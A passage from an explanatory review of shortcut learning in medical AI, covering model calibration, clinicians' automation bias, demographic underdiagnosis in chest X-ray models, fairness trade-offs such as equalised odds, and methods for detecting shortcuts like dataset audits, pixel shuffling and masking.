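| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more overconfident. The average calibration error also varied between specialties, from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this variation is noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that was 90% sure of every answer would have a calibration error of about 0.024 on a sample of that size.

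A calibration error of 0.10 doesn't imply that at least one in ten answers is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues infer this from it. The drain model has a calibration error of zero, yet it gives a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for 40 of 1,000 patients.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and see how often its answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* applied this method to clinical problems where inflexible reasoning leads to wrong answers. The best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were often wrong and overconfident, and smaller models were more overconfident. The method has the same weakness as an ensemble, because the same error can affect every answer and make the answers agree even when they are wrong.

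Researchers have not settled which measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions, and shows that the ranking can change with how researchers assess calibration, even for identical answers. For questions about medical images, *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found no earlier method that trained models to state calibrated confidence.

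These exam results are also averages over thousands of questions, so they don't show how confident a model is when familiar wording points to the wrong answer, which is the case that matters most for shortcuts. Such wording could raise the token probability of a wrong answer as easily as that of a right one. In the mirage experiments, models expressed no doubt when describing images they had never received.

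### Do clinicians notice?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians recognise and ignore a model's confident errors. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

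The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which researchers showed clinicians predictions from models, some of them deliberately biased. One model gave patients aged 80 or over a high risk of pneumonia because the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia score. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model's prediction. For this model, the maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

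Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The 2.3-point difference between the biased models with and without heat maps was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped a little, but they did not prevent the harm, even though they showed that the biased models were relying on the wrong parts of the image.

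Heat maps also added little in a second experiment. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice over contrary evidence. Experience reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

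### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't spot wrong predictions, perhaps the software should withhold them. In a later experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave this idea nearly ideal conditions. They knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones for realism. In place of a hidden prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them. The results for the conditions with wrong predictions, from 259 clinicians, were:

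| | Treatment accuracy | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong prediction hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to normal, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. The predictions still on display may also have drawn attention to other diseases. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first, but it wouldn't explain why only missed treatments stayed high.

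In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference. A real system would do worse than this one because it would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and a shortcut makes some wrong predictions look especially reliable.

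### Advice from language models

Training in AI use doesn't fully protect doctors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after adjustment. Since the other doctors received correct advice on all six cases, the gap reflects both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice.

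Written explanations may help more than heat maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with or without GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

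The data on wrong advice don't support the researchers' conclusion that the explanations helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with a step-by-step explanation, 25–31% with the bare diagnosis, and 63–80% with the ranked list. GPT-4 was also right more often when it explained its steps (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis), which accounts for some of the explanations' benefit. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the explanations, but they had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

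Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians first answered alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

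The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously, because the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when a majority of raters found at least one citation supportive and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases without a seemingly supportive citation and in only 8 of 23 cases with one. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support in the source. Still, citations were a reliable cue on average but appear to have misled the physicians when they seemed to support a wrong answer, much as a chest drain misleads a model.

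## How do shortcuts widen health disparities?

Shortcut errors fall on the patients for whom the cue points the wrong way. If many of these patients belong to one group, such as women, Black patients or people on low incomes, the shortcut makes the model less reliable for that group. This happens in four steps:

1. The group differs from other patients in the training data, for example in how common a disease is, how staff take the images or how doctors label them.
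2. The model can infer from the input which group a patient belongs to.
3. It uses the group, or something that accompanies it, to predict the diagnosis.
4. It makes more errors for members of the group who don't fit the pattern.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) counted diagnoses by race in MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital. Pleural effusion appears in 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients', which gives odds of 0.37 and 0.19. If a model recognised race and adjusted its predictions for these rates, it would roughly halve the odds of effusion for a Black patient. X-ray signs that gave a White patient a 60% risk would give a Black patient with the same signs a 44% risk. With a cut-off of 50%, the model would flag only the White patient.

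This model could be perfectly calibrated and might have a higher AUC than a model that ignored race, but it would still miss more of the Black patients who have an effusion. At a hospital where effusion is equally common in both groups, the adjustment would be wrong.

### Can a model tell which group a patient belongs to?

Radiologists generally assume that a medical image doesn't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images and 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals. Networks could also tell Black from White patients, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and up to 0.81 on mammograms.

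The researchers then looked for an obvious explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached about 0.65. The information was also spread across the image, since networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of it as with the whole. They did better than chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels, and they did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. However, the AUC was only 0.75 when the training data had an equal distribution of diseases. This could be due to a smaller training set or to some reliance on patterns of disease.

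Gichoya and colleagues never found the feature that revealed patients' race. They assumed that staff at two of the hospitals had X-rayed patients the same way regardless of race. Lotter (2024) reported that acquisition parameters influence how AI recognises race in chest X-rays, and that mitigating this influence reduces underdiagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites this result along with a 2023 study that identified race from pixel intensity counts, which record how many pixels have each shade of grey but not where they are.

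The way staff take an image could reveal the patient's race. If one group more often reaches the hospital through the emergency department, where staff use a portable machine, then the look of a portable image predicts both the group and the disease. This would be the same confounding that Zech and colleagues found between hospitals and wards. It would also be easier to fix than an anatomical cause, because a hospital can change its settings. But it may not fully explain how networks recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues' networks still did so when all the training images came from one type of equipment or one location, although that doesn't rule out different settings on the same machine.

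### Which patients do the models miss?

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined (707,626 images in total). They measured the *underdiagnosis rate*, the share of patients with a finding whom the network labels as having none. In the MIMIC data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women.

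The same groups had fewer false alarms, because the networks gave them scores that were shifted towards "healthy", as the race-adjusting model in the effusion example would. If the networks had only been less accurate for these patients, both kinds of error would have been more common. The pattern differed in the NIH collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease, perhaps because the collection had few images of the oldest patients, or because the NIH hospital admits only people whose illness it is studying.

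A shift of this kind doesn't prove that the networks used race. Glocker and colleagues repeated the analysis on MIMIC and then built a second test set by resampling, so that the racial groups had equal size, similar ages and the same disease rates:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| Sick patients wrongly cleared | 19% | 17% | 25% |
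| Sick patients wrongly cleared, resampled test set | 20% | 19% | 21% |

Most of the gap disappeared. It had also been just as large for a network trained on CheXpert, a collection with a different mix of patients, so it seems to depend more on the patients tested than on what the network had learned. Age is a likelier reason than the number of sick patients, which doesn't directly affect the share of them whom a network clears. Black patients in MIMIC were about five years younger than White patients on average, and younger patients may have milder findings that are easier to miss.

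This changes the explanation but not the result for patients. With the hospital's real mix of ages, the network would still have cleared a quarter of the Black patients who had something wrong and a fifth of the White ones.

Researchers measured all of these error rates on stored images and inferred the harm to patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues expect that if a hospital used such a model for triage, patients the model wrongly cleared would go to the back of the queue. How much this would hurt them depends on how soon a doctor would read the X-ray anyway, and on whether the doctor would have missed the same finding. Doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups, so a biased model could worsen care, leave it unchanged or even improve it.

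### Does the model use what it can infer?

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but their study did not measure diagnostic errors by race.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC X-rays, using different settings and training methods. For each model, they measured how well its internal features predicted patients' age, race and sex, and how much its error rates differed between groups. Error rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Models that encoded a characteristic more strongly also had larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise X-rays without findings, 0.71 for race when detecting effusion, and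 0.59 for sex when detecting a collapsed lung.

One would expect these correlations if the models used the characteristics as shortcuts, but they could have other explanations. For example, a training setting could both strengthen the encoding and widen the gap without either causing the other.

Glocker and colleagues argue that the usual test for whether a disease model encodes race does not show whether the model uses race. Researchers freeze the trained model, remove its last layer and train a new one to predict race from the same features. Suppose there are two features, and the disease score is their sum while race depends on their difference. Both predictions need both features, but the sum may carry no information about the difference. The new layer would predict race very well, even though the original layer did not use race to predict disease.

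To show that this matters in practice, the team applied the test to four networks. These are the AUCs for recognising Black patients on CheXpert X-rays:

| What the network had learned from | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs only | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.67 |

A network that has never seen an X-ray cannot have learned to diagnose by race, so if race can be predicted from its features, that shows only that information about race in the image reached the last layer. The researchers then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It was no better at detecting disease than the ordinary network, and in its features disease varied in a different direction from sex and race. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they did not rule it out, because their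 method relies partly on judging plots by eye. One gap remained after the resampling. On CheXpert, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

The shortcut test of Brown and colleagues avoids this problem. Applied to race, it works like this:

1. Give the disease model a second output that predicts race from the same features.
2. Vary how the second output affects training. A positive setting makes the features carry more information about race, and a negative one removes some of it. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings and trained five models with each.
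3. Freeze each model's features and measure how well they predict race.
4. Measure the gap in error rates between the groups, leaving out models that have become too inaccurate to be useful.
5. Check whether the gap grows with the encoding.

This test had found a slight dependence for effusion and no significant one for acne when applied to age, but it found a clear one for an enlarged heart when applied to race. The rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.47, and some of the models were fairer than the original without being less accurate. This is better evidence than a correlation between models that differ in many ways, because the researchers controlled the encoding. It isn't conclusive, since removing information about race may also remove whatever accompanies race, such as traces of the machine. The test also detects only whether there is a shortcut, not how much harm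 it does.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared 24 characteristics, including 20 other illnesses, using the features of six foundation models for 230,697 MIMIC X-rays. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of every feature that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then trained a new classifier on what was left and recorded how far its AUC fell, on average, across ten findings such as effusion.

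| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | Fall in AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the features, but removing it made almost no difference. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in the results, while the choice of foundation model explained none. Removing heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and age together lowered the AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between men and women or between age groups.

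AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, while removing race from the features lowered AUC by only 0.0015. Kim and colleagues conclude that encoding race, using it and being unfair are separate. This is convincing for accuracy, but less so for missed diagnoses. In the effusion example, halving the odds for a minority of patients would hardly change the overall ranking, and therefore the AUC, but it would push many sick Black patients below the cut-off. The study compared AUCs and did not test for this. Its method also removes only the information that a linear formula can find. A more flexible network could still predict sex and race from the cleaned features, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

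Whether a model uses race seems to depend on the disease. The evidence that it does is fairly good for an enlarged heart, mixed for effusion, and weak for X-rays without findings, where most of the gap goes away once the groups are comparable.

### Why a correction may fail at the next hospital

Developers can often close these gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary model missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Training methods designed to remove shortcuts closed the gap while keeping a similar AUC.

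The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a high AUC on MIMIC generally had a high AUC elsewhere too, but fairness carried over far less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they examined, the models that were fairer on MIMIC were less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship between fairness on MIMIC and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

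A simple identity shows how this can happen:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate)

A correction can remove the gap in error rates between groups at the hospital where a model was trained, but it doesn't control how much each group's error rate changes at another hospital. In one example, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared sick men and women there at almost the same rate. On MIMIC, which comes from a different hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. Data from the first hospital alone would not have revealed the problem.

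The choice of model matters even when a developer has data from only one hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing, across 42 combinations of new dataset, diagnosis and characteristic. On average, models whose features carried the least information about the characteristic had smaller gaps on the new datasets than models chosen for having the smallest gap on the original data. This makes sense if some gaps on the original data are small only because two effects happen to cancel out there. The result is also compatible with Glocker and colleagues' objection that encoding race doesn't prove a model uses it, because a model that encodes little about race still has less information to misuse when conditions change.

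In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, concludes that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients. Smaller hospitals usually can't, so they would need to measure a model's error rates for each patient group after installing it. When the study appeared in 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI.

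### When the label is unfair

A model can treat a group unfairly without taking a shortcut. Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Health systems used the algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict costs. Less money was spent on care for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, so an accurate prediction of costs underestimated how ill Black patients were. A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, uses the case to show how the choice of a proxy can build existing inequities into an algorithm.

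External validation would not have exposed this error if other hospitals also spent less on Black patients, and hiding race from the model would not have fixed it. The fault is in the label, so the remedy is to predict something closer to illness than spending is. In shortcut learning, the label is right but the model uses a spurious correlation to predict it.

Chest X-ray studies may have both problems. Their labels usually come from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether this software works equally well for all groups. The reports may also be wrong. If radiologists missed 10% of effusions in one group and 5% in another, a model that copied them exactly would appear to make no errors in either group, because the test labels would contain the same omissions. Resampling the test set cannot correct this, as Glocker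 and colleagues note, so someone would have to read the images again.

Biased labels can also create a shortcut. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, membership in that group predicts a negative label, and a model that can infer membership will fit the labels better by using it.

### Newer image models

Vision-language models could in principle avoid some of the bias in labels because they learn from images paired with reports instead of a list of diagnoses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one of these models, CheXzero, on five collections of chest X-rays. On the CheXpert test set, it detected three common findings about as well as three radiologists, or better, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94. But its rate of missed findings varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists'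 did.

The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain. If the test set of 666 X-rays had the same mix of patients as the whole collection, only about 36 X-rays came from Black patients, and even fewer of those showed any given disease. The reported p-values, as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, are too small for so few patients and apparently come from comparing resamples of the same images.

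Larger datasets give firmer results. On MIMIC, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. On a Spanish collection, researchers examined 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well. The share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of these findings, and by more than 20 points between young and old adults for 45.

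The researchers also asked three chest radiologists to guess the sex, age and race of 480 patients from their X-rays. The radiologists did well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier using CheXzero's features reached AUCs of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for young adults and 0.78 for Black patients. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that this encoding of demographic information could explain the missed diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues' argument implies that the classifier's results can't establish this. A network trained only on everyday photographs also reached 0.78 on CheXpert.

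*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) had earlier raised the same concern about another foundation model. It found that the model's features differed more between men and women, and between racial groups, than those of an ordinary network trained on CheXpert. Pretraining on more images evidently doesn't remove information about sex and race.

### Language models and the patient's identity

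Clinical notes reveal less about race than X-rays do, at least to older models. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) cites an earlier attempt to distinguish White from non-White patients by their notes, which reached an AUC of only 0.62. The study itself looked for every difference in content and wording that predicts race, and found that these differences lead models to make different recommendations. Differences in content may be partly medical, since some illnesses are more common in some groups, but wording is harder to justify as evidence because it depends on how a doctor writes about a patient.

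Researchers can also change the patient's group in a text and leave everything else the same, which is nearly impossible with an X-ray. According to the review of AI health literacy, Omar and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 emergency cases and wrote each one in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social characteristics. Across more than 1.7 million answers, nine language models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended a mental health assessment about six or seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

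Because the symptoms were identical, the differences must have come from the models using the patient's group. A plausible reason is that the training text often mentions mental illness together with these groups, which would make the group label a cue in the same way as a chest drain. Many of these patients would have received too much care of the wrong kind, whereas the X-ray models tended to overlook people.

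The effect varies by model and task. The structured test of ChatGPT Health found no significant effect of race or gender. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance all affected the answers, while education had less effect. One model, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out ethnic minorities when generating teaching cases. These differences probably don't reflect medical facts, since they varied between models.

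A patient's group can affect a model's advice even if nobody mentions it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains cases rewritten with changes to gender, style and format, so researchers can compare how these changes affect the treatment decisions of models and clinicians. Style is a likely source of unequal care. People who write in a second language make more mistakes, and anxious people may describe their symptoms dramatically or play them down. If a model gives less urgent advice to patients who write this way, its errors will concentrate in particular groups, and deleting race and gender from the message will not help. Comparing models with clinicians is useful because tone can be informative, and a nurse on the telephone also listens to it.

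### Equal error rates and levelling down

Most of these studies assume that gaps in error rates between groups should be eliminated. Their usual standard, *equalised odds*, requires a model to miss the same share of sick patients in every group and to raise false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. The rationale is that a sick person should not have a lower chance of diagnosis because of her race, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that this holds even if the disease is rarer in her group.

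But unless a model is perfect, equalised odds conflicts with other reasonable standards when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients and 800 of 1,000 old patients are sick, and a model wrongly clears 20% of the sick and correctly clears 80% of the healthy in both groups. It then clears 680 young patients, 40 of them sick, and 320 old patients, 160 of them sick. The error rates are equal, but an all-clear is wrong for 6% of the young patients who get one and 50% of the old patients who do.

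The same tension appears in the data. In Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' study, women and young patients had higher underdiagnosis rates in most of the collections, but when a model found nothing wrong, it was more likely to be right for them than for men and older patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that in models for recognising X-rays without findings, smaller gaps in error rates between groups went with larger gaps in calibration. For age, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85.

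The other objection is that a gap can be closed by making the model worse for the group it serves better. Suppose a model finds 90% of the sick patients in group A and 80% in group B, with the same false-alarm rate in both. Reducing group A's figure to 80% would satisfy equalised odds, but the model would miss 100 more of every 1,000 sick patients in group A without helping anyone in group B. Critics call this *levelling down*. If the model separates sick from healthy patients better in one group at every cut-off, no choice of cut-offs will equalise both kinds of error, and the only way left is to degrade some of the better group's predictions at random. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that this is ethical in medicine, where some groups are harder to diagnose.

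Equalising only the missed diagnoses is easier, because a hospital can use a lower cut-off for the group that the model tends to overlook. This helps those patients but also gives them more false alarms. The hospital must also know each patient's group, and self-reported race can change with age and circumstances. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of cut-offs, until some combinations contain too few patients to set one reliably. Letting the model abstain when it is unsure is another option, but it can widen the gaps between groups.

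Some corrections risk levelling down, but it isn't inevitable. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' tests on data from the original hospital, many corrected models had much smaller gaps and nearly the same AUC. Brown and colleagues found the same for race and an enlarged heart. Removing a shortcut can help the group it harmed without making the medical evidence less useful for everyone else. A hospital can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether a correction did this or levelled down, so it needs each group's error rates before and after the correction.

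## How can a shortcut be detected?

Developers can look for a shortcut in the training data, in a model's answers or inside the model. The training data can show that a cue is available, but not that a model uses it.

### Auditing the data before training

An August 2026 article in The Jerusalem Post, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets*, describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for checking a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Mathias Unberath, one of its developers, gives the example of skin images from two clinics. The cancer clinic uses its own type of camera and often places a ruler beside the lesion, so a model can learn to associate both with cancer, even though neither is present when a patient photographs a mole with a phone.

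Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the method works. It gives every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, two scores. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label, measured as mutual information:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. Take the invented archive in which 90% of the 200 patients with a chest drain have a collapsed lung, but only 2.5% of the 800 without one. The uncertainty is 0.72 bits for someone who knows nothing about the patient and 0.23 bits for someone who knows whether there is a drain, so the drain removes about two thirds of it. (G-AUDIT also rescales the result and corrects it for chance.)

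*Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The researchers measure it by training a network to make this prediction and comparing its output with the recorded values. A network might predict the drain just by recognising the collapsed lung, so they train separate networks on sick and healthy patients. They don't separate patients this way when the label is a consequence of what the input describes, such as death in intensive care, because looking only at patients who died can create correlations that don't exist among patients in general.

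Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled as malignant or benign. Some of the scores were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

The networks could predict the images' original height even after the researchers had resized them all, as in Alutaibi and Alazmi's retinal photographs. The original height probably indicates which camera or clinic an image came from.

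To find out how a utility as small as 0.05 could affect a diagnosis, the researchers added an artificial mark with that utility to the images, trained a model on them, and tested it with the link between mark and label reversed. The AUC was about 0.2 lower than when the link held. This is a worst case, since real cues are usually harder to see and rarely reverse completely.

An attribute with two high scores may be a shortcut, but a real sign of the disease would also score high on both, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge each one. The audit also doesn't establish that a model will use the attribute. Low scores are reassuring only about recorded attributes, and only about each one by itself. CheXpert has no labels for chest drains, so an audit of its records could not flag them. The method's forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified even barely perceptible artefacts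 in a test with hundreds of trained models, but the researchers had planted those artefacts and so knew what to score.

### Shuffling the pixels

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, look for cues that nobody has recorded. They randomly rearrange the pixels of every image, which destroys all anatomy but preserves the number of pixels of each brightness. Then they train a new network on the shuffled images. If it can still diagnose patients, brightness alone must predict the label. The researchers assume that a model's advantage from such cues disappears at other hospitals, and estimate its performance there as

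estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5.

They tried this on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients, including heart tracings and discharge summaries, in which they shuffled the words and letters. These are six of their 11 comparisons:

| Training data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
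| CheXpert chest X-rays | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. In three of the 11 comparisons, the estimate was no closer than the internal AUC to the AUC on the outside data, and in all three the model's AUC had dropped by 0.05 or less on that data. The method therefore underestimates the performance of some of the models that transfer best.

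Networks trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere, which supports the assumption that these cues are mostly local. The exception was the heart tracings, where the AUC was 0.60. One of the conditions in that dataset is an enlarged heart muscle, which often raises the voltage of the tracing. Shuffling leaves the voltages intact, so the method probably counted a real sign of the condition as a shortcut.

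A high AUC from a network trained on shuffled images doesn't prove that the ordinary model relies on brightness, because the network had nothing else to learn from. An AUC of 0.5 rules out only cues that survive shuffling, as brightness does. The test could miss the position of the patient's shoulders, which influenced DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 models.

### Hiding the diseased region

If a model can diagnose a lung disease from an X-ray with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something else. This test is like taking the image away from a language model, except that only the relevant part is removed. *Mask of Truth* trained networks on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. One version was complete, two had either the lungs or a rectangle around them blacked out, and the other two showed only the lungs or only the rectangle.

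Even with the whole rectangle removed, networks detected effusion with an AUC of at least 0.85 and pneumonia with 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. Networks trained on complete images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs.

Some real signs of disease may survive the masking. In an effusion, fluid collects around the lungs, so some of it can lie outside a mask that follows their outline. The outline also shows the shape of the lungs. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read some of the masked images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The test was small and had only one reader, but it suggests that the networks were using cues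 that doctors don't recognise as signs of disease.

Images with blacked-out areas differ from the complete images a network was trained on, so its accuracy may drop either because the mask removed evidence it relied on or because the mask disrupted its processing of the rest of the image. Sustained accuracy on masked images is therefore easier to interpret than a drop.

The same researchers found that a reassuring result can be misleading. They trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for the disease in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc removed, 0.44 when the mask hiding it was rectangular, and 0.78 with only the disc visible. One would expect these results from a model without a shortcut.

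The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, and the AUC rose to 1.0. The network had evidently learned to associate a larger disc with glaucoma, although disc size varies between populations and is not by itself a sign of the disease. The masking test had missed this because the cue was inside the region the researchers considered relevant.

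### Adding or removing a suspected cue

Someone who already suspects a particular cue can add it to an image or remove it and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take images that lack the cue and that the model doesn't assign to a given disease, add the cue, and score the model by the share it now assigns to that disease. They classify a model as relying on the cue if the share is above 85%, and as normal if it is below 10% for every cue and class they test.

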